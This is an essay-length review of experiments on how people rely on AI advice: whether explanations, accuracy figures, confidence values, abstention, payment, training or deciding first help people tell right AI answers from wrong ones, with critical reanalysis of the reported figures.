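The effect on decision quality is less clear. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) analysed 3,002 decisions from the experiment. Screeners with AI help were 19 percentage points more likely to agree with its recommendations, especially when it recommended rejection. Both kinds of AI help led to better decisions than working without AI, but adding rationales to the recommendations did not improve decisions further.

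The rationales do worse in a newer version of the study. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) reports that recommendations improved decisions only when shown without rationales. The rationales led people to reject more of the proposals that an expert panel wanted to advance. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment* reports that people agreed with the AI roughly 75% of the time both with and without rationales, compared with 54% among people who had not seen its recommendations. If those figures are right, the rationales cannot have raised average agreement by much, and their main effect was to make people reject more proposals.

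More rejections also meant that fewer weak proposals got through. That trade-off might suit a fraud department but not a competition looking for unusual ideas. The benchmark was the opinion of four experts rather than how the projects turned out, so a rationale that moved screeners away from the experts' view would count as harmful even if the experts were wrong.

The researchers think that people read the rationale instead of examining the proposal. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), an eye-tracking study, gives this idea some support. Explanations drew participants' attention away from the shift plan they were supposed to be judging. But participants accepted about as much advice with explanations as without them, so looking less at a proposal does not always lead people to accept more advice.

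### Readers who cannot check the answer

If explanations help only by letting people check an answer, they should not help people who cannot check it. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) describes an attempt to create that situation. The researchers gave 125 high school graduates hard mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, along with a language model's answers. Each participant saw eight answers, four of them correct, and judged whether each was correct.

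One group saw only the model's answers. Another also saw its reasoning trace, the long text it generates before answering, and a third saw a summary of the trace. The remaining groups saw an explanation written after the answer, which gave reasons either only for the answer or both for and against it.

| What participants saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
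| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points |
| Summary of the reasoning trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right, and that only the two-sided explanation improves their judgment. Their figures don't fully support this. The reasoning trace made people accept many more right answers and no more wrong ones, and the gap between acceptance of right and wrong answers was as large as with the two-sided explanation. Even the one-sided argument increased acceptance of right answers more than wrong ones. People did accept the fewest wrong answers with the two-sided explanation, which matters most where a missed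 error would do serious harm.

But each group had only 25 people and made only about 100 judgments of right answers and 100 of wrong ones. The paper reports no significance tests for these comparisons, and a 15-point difference between two gaps could easily be due to chance. If the improvement is real, it counts against a strict version of Fok and Weld's argument, because these participants mostly couldn't work out the answers. It fits better with their more moderate suggestion that explanations can let people partly check an answer.

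Participants' ratings suggest that people might partly check an answer by whether they find its reasoning trace helpful. When they found a trace helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly. Most of the answers with unhelpful traces were wrong, so finding a trace unhelpful was a useful warning. The one-sided arguments gave no such warning. People found 83% of them helpful, compared with 57% of the traces, and when they found one unhelpful, their judgments were right only half the time. Rewriting a model's rough working as a polished argument may therefore remove one of the few signs of error that a non-expert can see.

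### What expertise adds

An expert may find it easy to check an explanation that a lay person can't. The second part of the skin study, with 153 primary care physicians, seems to show this. The physicians had to name the disease in a photograph, with up to three guesses, which was harder than the lay participants' task. Without AI, their first guess was right 11.5% of the time. AI help raised this by 21.5 percentage points. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy hardly changed, whatever kind of explanation they saw. Xu and colleagues take this to mean that the physicians relied on their own training and resisted wrong advice.

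Accuracy is a poor measure of resistance to wrong advice in this task. The physicians' top diagnoses were so rarely right that wrong advice could do little to lower their accuracy. A physician who replaced her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis would have followed bad advice with no change in her score. The physicians also seem to have rejected a lot of good advice. The AI was right on about 79% of cases, but the physicians' top diagnosis was right on only about 33% even with its help, so they put its correct diagnosis first in at most about four in ten of the cases where it offered one.

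Xu and colleagues also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students, who relied on the AI more than the physicians did, whether it was right or wrong. Because both groups did the same task, this comparison avoids the difference in difficulty between the lay and medical tasks. The researchers classed participants as deferential if they were right only when the AI was right, and found more of them among the students. However, someone who knows little dermatology will seldom be right when the AI is wrong, even without following it, so this measure partly reflects a lack of knowledge.

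Physicians' accuracy rose by 17.7 points with written explanations and by about 26 points with the bare prediction, though the difference could be chance. If physicians had used the explanations to check the AI, the explanations should have helped more than the bare prediction, so whatever protected the physicians probably came from their own knowledge. One benefit of the explanations was that physicians who saw them were more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, which can help a doctor know when to ask for a second opinion. Physicians working without AI were barely more confident when they were right.

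The AI also influenced physicians. The share who counted as deferential was 19 percentage points higher when they saw the AI's diagnosis and written explanation before forming their own view than when they diagnosed first.

The format of an explanation seems to affect specialists' accuracy. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 patients from scans and short case descriptions. Some worked alone. The others saw a language model's diagnosis in one of three formats: a standard answer with little or no explanation, a list of the five most likely diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a step-by-step argument for one diagnosis. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step argument were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those working alone, 7.2 points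 more accurate than those who saw the standard answer and 9.7 points more accurate than those who saw the list.

The table shows how often they gave the same diagnosis as the model. For the list, only its first diagnosis counts.

| Format | Right diagnosis, sound explanation | Right diagnosis, faulty explanation | Wrong diagnosis, faulty explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard answer | 90.1% | 81.2% | 30.6% |
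| List of five diagnoses | 87.7% | 75.0% | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step argument | 90.8% | 94.0% | 30.4% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians recognize and correct the model's errors. Radiologists did follow wrong diagnoses less often with it than with the list of five diagnoses, where they followed them 80% of the time. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that seeing five named options may stop physicians from thinking of a sixth. But radiologists followed wrong diagnoses just as often with the step-by-step argument as with the standard answer. They also followed right diagnoses slightly more often when the argument for those diagnoses was faulty. If they had been checking the steps, the faults should have made them more doubtful.

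Part of the gain in accuracy may have come from better advice. The model was right on 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step, 15 with the standard answer and 13 with the first diagnosis on the list. The advantage of the step-by-step format remained when Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for this statistically, but it was not significant when they looked only at cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong. The figures on wrong advice also rest on only four to seven cases per format, and these were not all the same cases, so a single misleading scan could account for much of the difference.

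Expertise may protect people least when a question has no definite answer. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 specialists in causal inference analyse data with an AI agent and recommend whether to continue a policy. At four points, the specialists had to choose between two defensible methods. A coin toss decided which method the agent would favor, and the agent made the best honest case for it. The participants, who didn't know about the coin toss, chose the agent's method 86% of the time.

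Both methods were defensible, so following the agent was not a mistake. The experiment had no group that heard the agent's preference without its arguments, so the arguments may not have caused the deference. But the experiment shows that experts may exercise little independent judgment when they cannot prove an AI wrong. When Herdagdelen and colleagues asked participants to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments but only 15% mentioned the agent, so a colleague reading the justifications would have had little reason to suspect its influence.

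## Telling people how accurate the algorithm is

Of all the remedies, telling people how accurate an algorithm is should be the most likely to make their reliance depend on its quality. A true accuracy figure differs between a good algorithm and a poor one, whereas an explanation can be equally convincing for both. People who learn that one program is right 85% of the time and another 55% have a reason to follow the first more often than the second.

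Designers can tell people about an algorithm's accuracy in three ways. A single accuracy figure for the whole system could help people choose between algorithms, but it doesn't show which answers are wrong. A confidence value for each answer could help them pick out the doubtful ones. Designers can also state what information the algorithm lacks, so people can see when they have something to add.

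### Judging accuracy without a figure

Part of the case for accuracy figures is that people judge accuracy badly without them. Green and Chen (2019), in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, had 1,156 people predict whether criminal defendants would miss their trial or be arrested before it, and 732 people predict whether borrowers would default. Each participant read 40 short profiles and estimated each person's risk. One group worked alone. The others saw the estimate of a statistical risk assessment similar to those that courts and lenders use, presented in one of five ways:

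- as a plain number
- as an answer already filled in, which participants could change
- after participants had made their own estimate
- with a list of the facts that raised or lowered the risk
- with the true outcome shown after each prediction

Everyone doing the same task used the same model, but each person saw a different random set of profiles, so the model performed better for some participants than for others. Green and Chen tested whether people moved further towards the model's estimates when those estimates were better. They did this for five presentations in each of two tasks, giving ten tests. Reliance rose with the quality of the estimate in only one test, the loan task with the list of facts. It fell as quality rose in three tests and had no significant link to quality in the other six. People's ratings of the model's accuracy never rose with its actual performance, and in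 three of the ten tests they fell as it improved.

Some of this failure was unavoidable. The scoring depended on what actually happened, so an estimate of 30% risk earned 0.91 points if the borrower repaid and 0.51 if the borrower defaulted. The estimate was equally sound either way, because nobody can foresee which of several similar borrowers will default. The model's average score also differed little. If the model correctly put every risk at 30%, luck alone would make its average over 40 profiles vary by about 0.03 between participants. So the experiment shows that people don't notice small differences in quality unaided. They might still notice a large difference. They might also respond to a stated difference, but Green and Chen gave nobody an accuracy figure.

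In the pretrial task, showing people the outcomes lowered their scores. People who saw only the model's estimate averaged 0.774, while those who also learned each outcome averaged 0.751, about the same as people working alone (0.750). On the first profile, 42.9% of the outcome group gave exactly the model's estimate. On later profiles, an average of only 26.4% did, because many had started to answer 0% or 100%. An estimate of 30% can look wrong whatever happens, because a defendant either appears or doesn't.

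### Disclosing one figure for the system

*The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues, 2024) tested disclosure directly in a lie-detection experiment. The researchers used transcripts of a 1950s American game show in which three contestants all claimed to be the same person and two of them were lying. OpenAI's language model GPT-4 had picked the honest contestant in 56% of 132 transcripts, compared with 33% for guessing. The researchers then assembled three sets of five transcripts. GPT-4 was right on one transcript in the low-quality set, two in the medium-quality set and three in the high-quality set, so the sets imitated advisors with 20%, 40% and 60% accuracy.

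Each participant judged one set alone, then saw the AI's guesses and could switch to them. Only some participants knew the AI's accuracy.

| AI's accuracy | Accuracy hidden | Accuracy disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Final answers significantly worse than people's own | No drop |
| 40% | Slightly worse, possibly by chance | No improvement |
| 60% | Significantly better | Significantly better |

Telling people how accurate the advisors were significantly reduced reliance on the two weaker ones and left reliance on the best one about the same. A remedy that takes quality into account should have this effect, and this result is among the clearest examples in the research on algorithm aversion.

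Bhattacharya and colleagues also asked participants how accurate they expected the AI to be. People relied too much on the weaker advisors because they expected them to be more accurate than they were. The best advisor was about as accurate as people expected, so learning its accuracy gave them no reason to change how much they relied on it. On this account, disclosure corrects mistaken expectations, so it should increase reliance on an algorithm that is more accurate than people think. The experiment didn't test that, because none of its advisors was much more accurate than people expected.

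Each set had only five transcripts, so a few unusual ones could have affected the results. People working alone also did worse than chance on the low-quality set, so the transcripts that misled GPT-4 seem to have misled people too. The comparison between hidden and disclosed accuracy is still fair, because both groups judged the same transcripts.

The task also made the figures unusually easy to interpret. With three contestants, anyone can work out that guessing succeeds a third of the time, so an advisor with 20% accuracy is clearly worse than guessing. People have no such benchmark for judging an 18.4% error in a share price forecast. That may be why, in Tse and colleagues' experiment, forecasters who had not practised moved about as far towards an algorithm with that error as towards one with a 4.9% error.

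### Comparing the figure with one's own accuracy

To use an accuracy figure, people have to compare it with something, usually their own accuracy. In the model that Bhattacharya and colleagues use to derive their predictions, a person switches to the AI's answer if the AI is more likely to be right than they are. The researchers assume that people know how likely they are to be right.

People often don't know how accurate their own judgments are. More confident people were not more accurate in any of Green and Chen's ten tests, and they were less accurate in two. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) found that people who checked facts with an AI's help responded too little to its predictions, mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgment rather than because they had too little confidence in the AI. Telling people how accurate the AI is doesn't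 correct that overconfidence.

Telling people how accurate an algorithm is can lead them to the wrong choice when the figure lies between their actual accuracy and what they believe it to be. Suppose a woman is right 55% of the time but believes she is right 75% of the time. If she learns that an algorithm is right 65% of the time, she will keep her own answers and miss a gain of 10 percentage points. A man who is right 70% of the time but believes he is right only 50% of the time will follow an algorithm that is right 60% of the time and become less accurate. The woman would still choose correctly if the algorithm were right 85% or 40% of the time, so giving the figure alone works best when the algorithm is far better or far worse than its user.

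A false accuracy figure can do more harm. Green and Chen cite earlier experiments in which people trusted algorithms that were described as accurate but actually presented random information. In other experiments, people relied on algorithms even when they were told that the algorithms had low accuracy.

### A confidence value for each answer

An overall accuracy figure can't help someone decide which of an algorithm's answers to reject, but a confidence value for each answer might. Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers (2023), in *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance*, tested confidence values with algorithms of different quality. They asked 135 people to identify everyday objects, such as a bear or a clock, in 192 images blurred by varying amounts of visual noise. Participants chose one of 16 categories, saw an image classifier's advice and then gave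 a final answer. They learned the correct answer after every image.

Each person worked with a classifier that was less accurate than people, about as accurate, or more accurate. Some saw only the classifier's top choice highlighted. Others saw all 16 categories shaded green, with darker shades for higher probabilities.

Showing confidence raised the odds of a correct final answer by 14% with the best classifier, lowered them by 23% with the worst, and made no significant difference with the middle one. Someone who would otherwise identify 60% of the images correctly would reach about 63% with the best classifier and fall to about 54% with the worst.

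Showing confidence made people worse at adjusting their overall reliance to the quality of the system. The odds that people would change their first answer rose by 56% with the worst classifier and 41% with the middle one, but fell by 30% with the best. Someone who would otherwise change 30% of their answers would change about 40% with the worst classifier and 23% with the best.

It probably helped people with the best classifier tell its right answers from its wrong ones, since they changed fewer answers but were right more often. Tejeda Lemus and colleagues suggest that people who felt sure of their own answer kept it when they could see that the classifier was unsure.

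Even with the worst classifier, final answers were more accurate on average than first answers, so the display reduced the benefit of advice without making the advice harmful. Some of the extra switching may have come from the shading, which also showed the classifier's second and third choices. The effects are also less certain than the published margins of error imply. The analysis adjusted for how noisy each image was, but the paper mentions no adjustment for differences between people. With 20 to 24 people in each group, a few who were unusually good at the task could account for part of the result.

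### Whether confidence tracks correctness

The confidence values were the probabilities that the classifier assigned to the 16 categories. A neural network produces such numbers for any image, and they need not match how often it is right. Researchers call the values calibrated if, for example, 80% of the answers with a confidence of 80% are correct. One common measure of the mismatch, expected calibration error, sorts answers into groups by confidence and takes a weighted average:

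calibration error = sum over groups of (share of answers in the group × gap between average confidence and accuracy)

Suppose an AI is 80% accurate on half of its cases and 30% accurate on the other half, so it is 55% accurate overall. Its user would be 70% accurate on each half without the AI, but follows it whenever its displayed confidence is above 70%. The accuracy of the user's final decisions then depends entirely on the confidence displayed for each case.

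| Confidence displayed for each half | Calibration error | User's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 80% and 30% | 0 points | 75% |
| 55% and 55% | 0 points | 70% |
| 95% and 75% | 30 points | 55% |

An AI that is less accurate than its user can still improve the user's decisions if its confidence values show which answers are likely to be right. If those values are inflated, the user follows all of its advice and does worse than without it. The middle row shows that calibration alone isn't enough. An AI that displays its average accuracy beside every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its user can't tell which answers are more reliable than others.

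In the image experiment, the least accurate classifier also had the highest calibration error, possibly because it was the only one of the three not trained on noisy images. Tejeda Lemus and colleagues suspect that its confidence misled people, but they can't separate the effect of poor calibration from that of poor accuracy. Participants saw the right answer after each image, so they could have learned to discount the classifier's confidence, but this feedback evidently didn't protect them fully.

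Inaccurate algorithms may often be poorly calibrated too, because unfamiliar cases can reduce both accuracy and calibration. In those cases, the confidence display is least useful as a warning when people most need one.

### How people use confidence and feedback

Under favorable conditions, people adjust their reliance to an algorithm's quality without being told its accuracy. Tejeda, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *AI-Assisted Decision-making*, used a similar image task with three classifiers. Sixty people saw the advice with the image, and another 75 gave their own answer first. All of them saw the classifier's confidence and the correct answer after each image, but nobody told them how accurate the classifier was.

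When people see advice from the start, researchers can't observe what they would have answered alone. Tejeda and colleagues estimated this from each person's answers on images without advice and from other people's answers on the same image. If people would be right with probability *h* on their own, and they switch to the AI's answer in a share *a* of disagreements, then on images where the AI is right

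accuracy with advice = h + (1 − h)·a

If people would get 50% of those images right alone and 80% right with advice, they must switch to the classifier's answer in 60% of disagreements. The full model estimates this rate separately for each classifier and for different levels of the person's and the classifier's confidence.

People switched to the classifier's advice more often when the classifier was more accurate, when it was confident, and when they were unsure themselves. The group that answered first, whose switches the researchers could observe directly, showed the same pattern. Even people with the worst classifier became more accurate, because they tended to use its advice when they were unsure and it was confident.

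Tejeda and colleagues also compared people's average strategies with randomly generated ones. People did better than 97% of the random strategies with the worst classifier, 87% with the middle one and 92% with the best. Random strategies are fairly easy to beat, because many make little sense, such as following the classifier only when it is unsure. But the comparison shows that people weren't following advice indiscriminately.

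The same team reported similar results with 132 people in *An Empirical Investigation of Reliance on AI-Assistance in a Noisy-Image Classification Task* (2022). Participants came close to the accuracy they would have reached by always choosing correctly between their own answer and the classifier's. The team concluded that participants showed no automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice without enough checking. However, the team tested for this by comparing participants with someone who accepts every answer from the classifier, and people can beat that standard while still accepting too many wrong answers.

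The paper also gives three reasons why people did so well. Most people are experts at recognizing everyday objects, rating their own confidence made them stop and think, and feedback taught them how good the classifier was. The feedback was much clearer than in the pretrial task. If the classifier labels a picture of a dog "bear", it is wrong, but a defendant's appearance in court doesn't prove that a 30% risk estimate was wrong.

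The two 2022 experiments show that people can learn which systems and which answers to follow when they know the task well and see clear results. Neither experiment compared people who saw confidence values with people who didn't, so they can't show how much the values contributed.

### An AI that sometimes gives no advice

A designer can also have the AI withhold its least confident answers. Suppose an AI is right on 90% of one half of its cases and 50% of the other half. If it advises only on the stronger half, a person who is right 70% of the time and accepts all of its advice will be right 80% of the time overall, even if they can't judge individual answers. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky recommend a related policy for fact-checking, in which the AI decides the cases it is confident about and people decide the rest with full access to its predictions. They find that almost all of the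 benefit comes from dividing the cases rather than from showing people the predictions.

Withholding advice might also change how people treat the advice they do get. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) tested this with 455 people who made eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card. Each decision had two good options and two or three clearly worse ones. One group got advice on every decision. The other group read that the AI would advise when its input was likely to help, and the AI gave them no advice on two of the middle four decisions. Nobody learned whether their answers were right. Everyone got advice on the last two decisions, and the researchers measured how often people switched to the AI's recommendation on those.

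Among the 115 people who rated their financial skills highest, 53.3% accepted the advice if the AI had sometimes withheld it, compared with 38.2% if it had always advised. Among the other 340, acceptance was lower if the AI had sometimes withheld advice (68.1%) than if it had always advised (73.4%), though this difference could be due to chance. The change differed significantly between the two groups (p = 0.016). It was larger in the confident group, but that group was much smaller, so the two changes nearly cancel across the whole sample.

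Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the result to mental effort. Confident people reported less effort when the AI sometimes withheld advice, perhaps because they had fewer recommendations to reconcile with their own opinions. But by their estimate, reduced effort accounts for only about 2.3 percentage points of the roughly 15-point difference in acceptance. They found no sign that confident people thought better of the AI's advice when it advised selectively.

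The researchers chose at random which decisions got no advice, so people could learn nothing about the AI's quality from when it withheld advice. Acceptance still rose among confident people. If an AI withholds its worst answers, people should rely more on the rest, but this experiment suggests that an AI could gain some of the same acceptance by withholding answers at random. All of the advice was correct, so the experiment can't show whether people would also have accepted more wrong advice.

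Some evidence suggests that the extra acceptance was useful. Among confident people, acceptance increased more when their first answer was a poor option than when it was already a good one, and their final answers improved relative to those of less confident people. These analyses were exploratory and the groups were small. The participants also received no wrong advice, so accepting a recommendation could only help or make no difference.

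### What the algorithm doesn't know

An accuracy figure also doesn't show how much an algorithm adds to what its user already knows. Two programs can both be right 80% of the time, but one may make the same mistakes as its user while the other gets those cases right. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) show mathematically in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* that the effect of an AI's help depends partly on how valuable its information is beyond what the person already has.

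People often have information that the algorithm lacks. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) found that professional radiologists performed better when given contextual information that the AI lacked, but not, on average, when given the AI's predictions.

People tend to use such information poorly, as the demand forecasters in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* did when they gave the algorithm's predictions the same weight every time. Suppose an algorithm uses price and season to predict sales of 100 umbrellas. A shop manager knows that a festival will add 40, so true demand is 140. She would have put ordinary demand at 110, so her own forecast is 150. If she averages the two forecasts she gets 125, which is 15 too low. The next week there is no festival and true demand is 100. She averages her 110 with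 the algorithm's 100 and is 5 too high. She would do better with a different rule:

final forecast = algorithm's forecast + effect of what the algorithm doesn't know

This gives 140 in the festival week and 100 in the ordinary one. To apply the rule, she must know that the algorithm ignores festivals. In the demand experiments, telling people which inputs the algorithm uses reduced error, and teaching them to follow this rule reduced it further.

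Telling people about the inputs helps them decide when to depart from an algorithm's answer, but it doesn't help them recognize a poor algorithm, because good and bad algorithms can use the same inputs. The rule also depends on the algorithm using its inputs well. If a bad model predicted 60 umbrellas in the festival week, the manager would add 40 and forecast 100, which is 40 too low. Averaging the model's 60 with her own forecast of 150 would give 105, so her own forecast would be the closest of the three. People therefore need to know that the algorithm is accurate on ordinary cases before they adopt the rule.

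Designers may also leave information out on purpose. Green and Chen's pretrial model did not use race, but the profiles participants read included it. When the model's estimate was higher than the average estimate of people working alone, participants who saw the plain number moved halfway towards it for Black defendants (0.50) but only slightly for white defendants (0.12). A list of missing inputs should therefore distinguish facts the algorithm couldn't use from facts nobody should use.

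General warnings about an algorithm's limits are common but hard to apply. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court required such a warning with scores from COMPAS, a criminal risk assessment, and told courts to use discretion with each defendant. Green and Chen object that using this discretion requires people to judge the quality of individual predictions, which their participants could not reliably do. Their participants were lay people, so judges might do better.

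### When accuracy information improves discernment

An accuracy figure has to describe the cases that people face. GPT-4 was right on 56% of all the game-show transcripts but only 20% of those in the low-quality set. If Bhattacharya and colleagues had given the overall figure to people with that set, it would have been true of the model but would probably have encouraged them to accept bad advice. A hospital runs the same risk if it relies on a developer's figure from a different group of patients.

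People also need to know their own accuracy on the same kind of case, and a short trial may not be enough to establish it. Suppose a person who is right 70% of the time compares herself with an algorithm that is right 55% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. The algorithm will have more correct answers about one time in eight after 20 cases, but only about one time in 90 after 100 cases.

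When single outcomes depend heavily on chance, reporting them in groups would probably help. A loan officer learns little from one default after a 30% risk estimate. If 16 of 50 borrowers with that estimate defaulted, she can see that the estimates are about right, and if 30 did, that something is wrong.

An organization needs to check confidence values in a similar way before displaying them. If answers given with 90% confidence are right only 60% of the time, it can correct the values or leave them out, as Tejeda Lemus and colleagues suggest when calibration is poor. It also needs to repeat the check whenever the developer replaces the model or the cases change, because users who have learned to rely on the old values may trust the new ones too.

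## Getting people to check the advice

Even well-calibrated confidence values don't help people who accept an AI's answers without checking them. Some interventions try to make people examine the advice first, for example by paying them for accuracy, showing them the AI's mistakes or slowing them down. A fall in over-reliance doesn't by itself show that these interventions work, because people may just have become more suspicious of all advice.

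### Paying people to be right

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three preregistered experiments with 1,372 people. Participants tried to solve seven puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants with AI help could open a chat with GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI. Hidden instructions, assigned at random, made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, each with a short justification.

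In the first experiment, people working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with access to the AI solved 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong, although they opened the chat for only about half of the puzzles. When they opened it, they followed 92.7% of the right advice and 79.8% of the wrong advice. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with little scrutiny. The 79.8% figure probably overstates the AI's influence, because the wrong advice matched the mistakes people tend to make on their own.

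The third experiment tested a way to reduce this. Of 450 people, 238 earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and they learned immediately whether each answer was right. The other 212 got no bonus and no feedback. Everyone also solved one puzzle without the AI.

| | No payment or feedback | Payment and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Followed right advice | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Followed wrong advice | 80.0% | 57.7% |
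| d′ | 0.31 | 1.22 |
| Accuracy without the AI | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |

People who received both payment and feedback rejected more than twice as much wrong advice (42.3% compared with 20.0%) and accepted slightly more right advice. The combination was therefore quality-sensitive, and it produced a large improvement in d′, which measures the ability to tell right advice from wrong.

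Much of this improvement may have come from better puzzle-solving. Unaided accuracy rose by 22 points, and someone who has solved a puzzle can reject a wrong answer without judging the AI. In the group with payment and feedback, people who rejected wrong advice nearly always gave the right answer instead. If rejections had risen only in proportion to unaided accuracy, they would have reached about 30%, a rise that would account for a little under half of the actual increase. This is a rough estimate, because the people who opened the chat may have been better or worse at the puzzles than those who didn't.

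Payment and feedback also didn't reduce the damage from the AI's errors. Compared with working alone, wrong AI advice lowered accuracy by about 12 points in the group without payment and feedback and about 19 points in the group with them. The difference could be due to chance, but bad advice can also lower accuracy more for people who are right more often on their own.

Because Shaw and Nave combined payment with feedback, their experiment can't show whether the payment or the feedback mattered. An employer can often reward accuracy, but people who check an AI's work seldom find out immediately whether they were right.

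*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested payment on its own and found that it helped much less. In five experiments, the researchers asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the color of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, choosing questions that their language model almost always got wrong. Participants could decline to answer. In three of the experiments, some people gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining.

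The table shows the results of the experiment that reminded people of these stakes before every question.

| | Declined to answer | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No AI, no payment | 32% | 28% |
| No AI, payment | 41% | 27% |
| AI available, no payment | 2% | 11% |
| AI available, payment | 8% | 16% |

With payment, people who had the AI declined a little more often and gave a few more right answers, but they still answered most questions wrongly. Under the payment rule, their answers would have cost them about 36 cents over six questions, compared with 3 cents for people without the AI and nothing for declining every question. They may have kept answering because the AI made them more confident. In another of the experiments, which offered no payment in some groups, average confidence was 76 out of 100 with the AI and 30 without it.

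These experiments can't show how payment affects the acceptance of right advice, because almost none of the advice was right. With payment, people asked for advice on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3. That change would probably have been harmful with a better AI, because someone who decides not to ask can't know whether the advice would have been right. People also became better at rejecting advice they had seen. When the advice appeared automatically, payment raised the share of right answers from 7% to 14%.

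One likely reason for the smaller effect is that effort doesn't help much with film trivia. People can work out the price of the ball by thinking harder, but not the color of a uniform. In two of the three experiments with payment, payment made no difference to the accuracy of people without the AI. So payment may help mainly when people can check the answer, as with explanations that users can verify. The missing feedback could also explain the smaller effect, since the two sets of experiments differed in both the type of question and the feedback.

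### Showing people the AI's mistakes

Training is another way to make people more critical. In *To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024), 234 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. They judged two sets of ten, each time first alone and then with an AI's verdict and the words it had highlighted. The AI was right on eight reviews in each set. Between the sets, 177 participants did a debugging exercise on eight more reviews. They corrected the AI's highlights, said whether its verdict was right and then saw what they had missed. The other 57 judged the same eight reviews without feedback.

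After the exercise, people who had been wrong switched to the AI's right answer in 30% of cases, down from 38%. People who had been right kept their answer against the AI's wrong one in 61% of cases, down from 64%. They relied on the AI less but were no better at spotting its mistakes, and their accuracy fell from 67% to 63%. They would have been right 80% of the time if they had always accepted the AI's answer.

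He and colleagues suggest that people relied on the AI less because the exercise exposed its weaknesses early. The AI was wrong on half of the practice reviews but only a fifth of the others, so the exercise did make it look worse than it was. But people's opinion of the AI hardly changed, and both before and after the exercise they thought it had been right on about six reviews out of ten.

The exercise may not have caused the drop in reliance. Changes in reliance did not differ significantly across the groups, including the one that skipped the exercise. People may have been tired, because the session took 51 minutes on average. The experiment gives good reason to doubt that the exercise helps, but only weak evidence that it does harm.

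Two of the same researchers had earlier tested a tutorial meant to correct people's view of themselves and the AI. In *Knowing About Knowing*, He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023) gave 249 people two sets of six logic questions, with an AI that was right on four in each set. Between the sets, about half took a four-question tutorial that showed them the right answers, explained why their wrong choices were wrong and revealed that the AI had been wrong twice.

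The tutorial had no significant overall effect on reliance or accuracy. The researchers then looked separately at people who had overestimated their score on the first set and people who had underestimated it.

| | Overestimated their score: before → after | Underestimated their score: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to right advice | 24% → 36% | 68% → 45% |
| Kept a right answer against wrong advice | 29% → 52% | 72% → 30% |
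| Accuracy | 46% → 51% | 73% → 55% |

He and colleagues conclude that the tutorial can help people who overrate themselves and harm people who underrate themselves, perhaps because the second group came to feel superior to the AI. The first group's gains were not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

Luck could produce the same pattern without any effect of the tutorial. If everyone had a 57% chance of answering each question correctly, about the average in the experiment, scores on six questions would typically vary by 20 percentage points through luck alone. Someone with a lucky first set would probably have done better than they thought, so the researchers would count them as underestimating their score. On the second set, their accuracy would tend to fall back towards 57%. The opposite would happen to someone with an unlucky first set. He and colleagues can't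 rule this out because they compared each group only with its own earlier results.

Neither the exercise nor the tutorial helped people much in predicting which answers would be wrong. More specific training may do better. In an experiment by Chiang and Yin, which He and colleagues cite, a short lesson explained that a model's performance can differ between kinds of data. The lesson reduced over-reliance on the model when the data were unlike its training data. Such a lesson teaches people where to be careful, but it may also make them reject right answers on data unfamiliar to the model.

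### Deciding first or waiting

Designers can also change the order or speed of a decision so that people have to think before they accept advice. Researchers call this cognitive forcing. Buçinca and colleagues introduced three versions in 2021. People have to ask for the AI's advice in the first, give their own answer before seeing the advice in the second, and wait for it to appear in the third.

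*Adaptive interventions for both accuracy and time in AI-assisted human decision making* (Swaroop, Buçinca and Doshi-Velez, 2023) tested the second version in small pilot studies. Participants prescribed medicines to imaginary aliens, using each alien's symptoms and a list of treatment rules. Usually two medicines would work, but one was better. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, the second-best 30% of the time and a wrong one 10% of the time.

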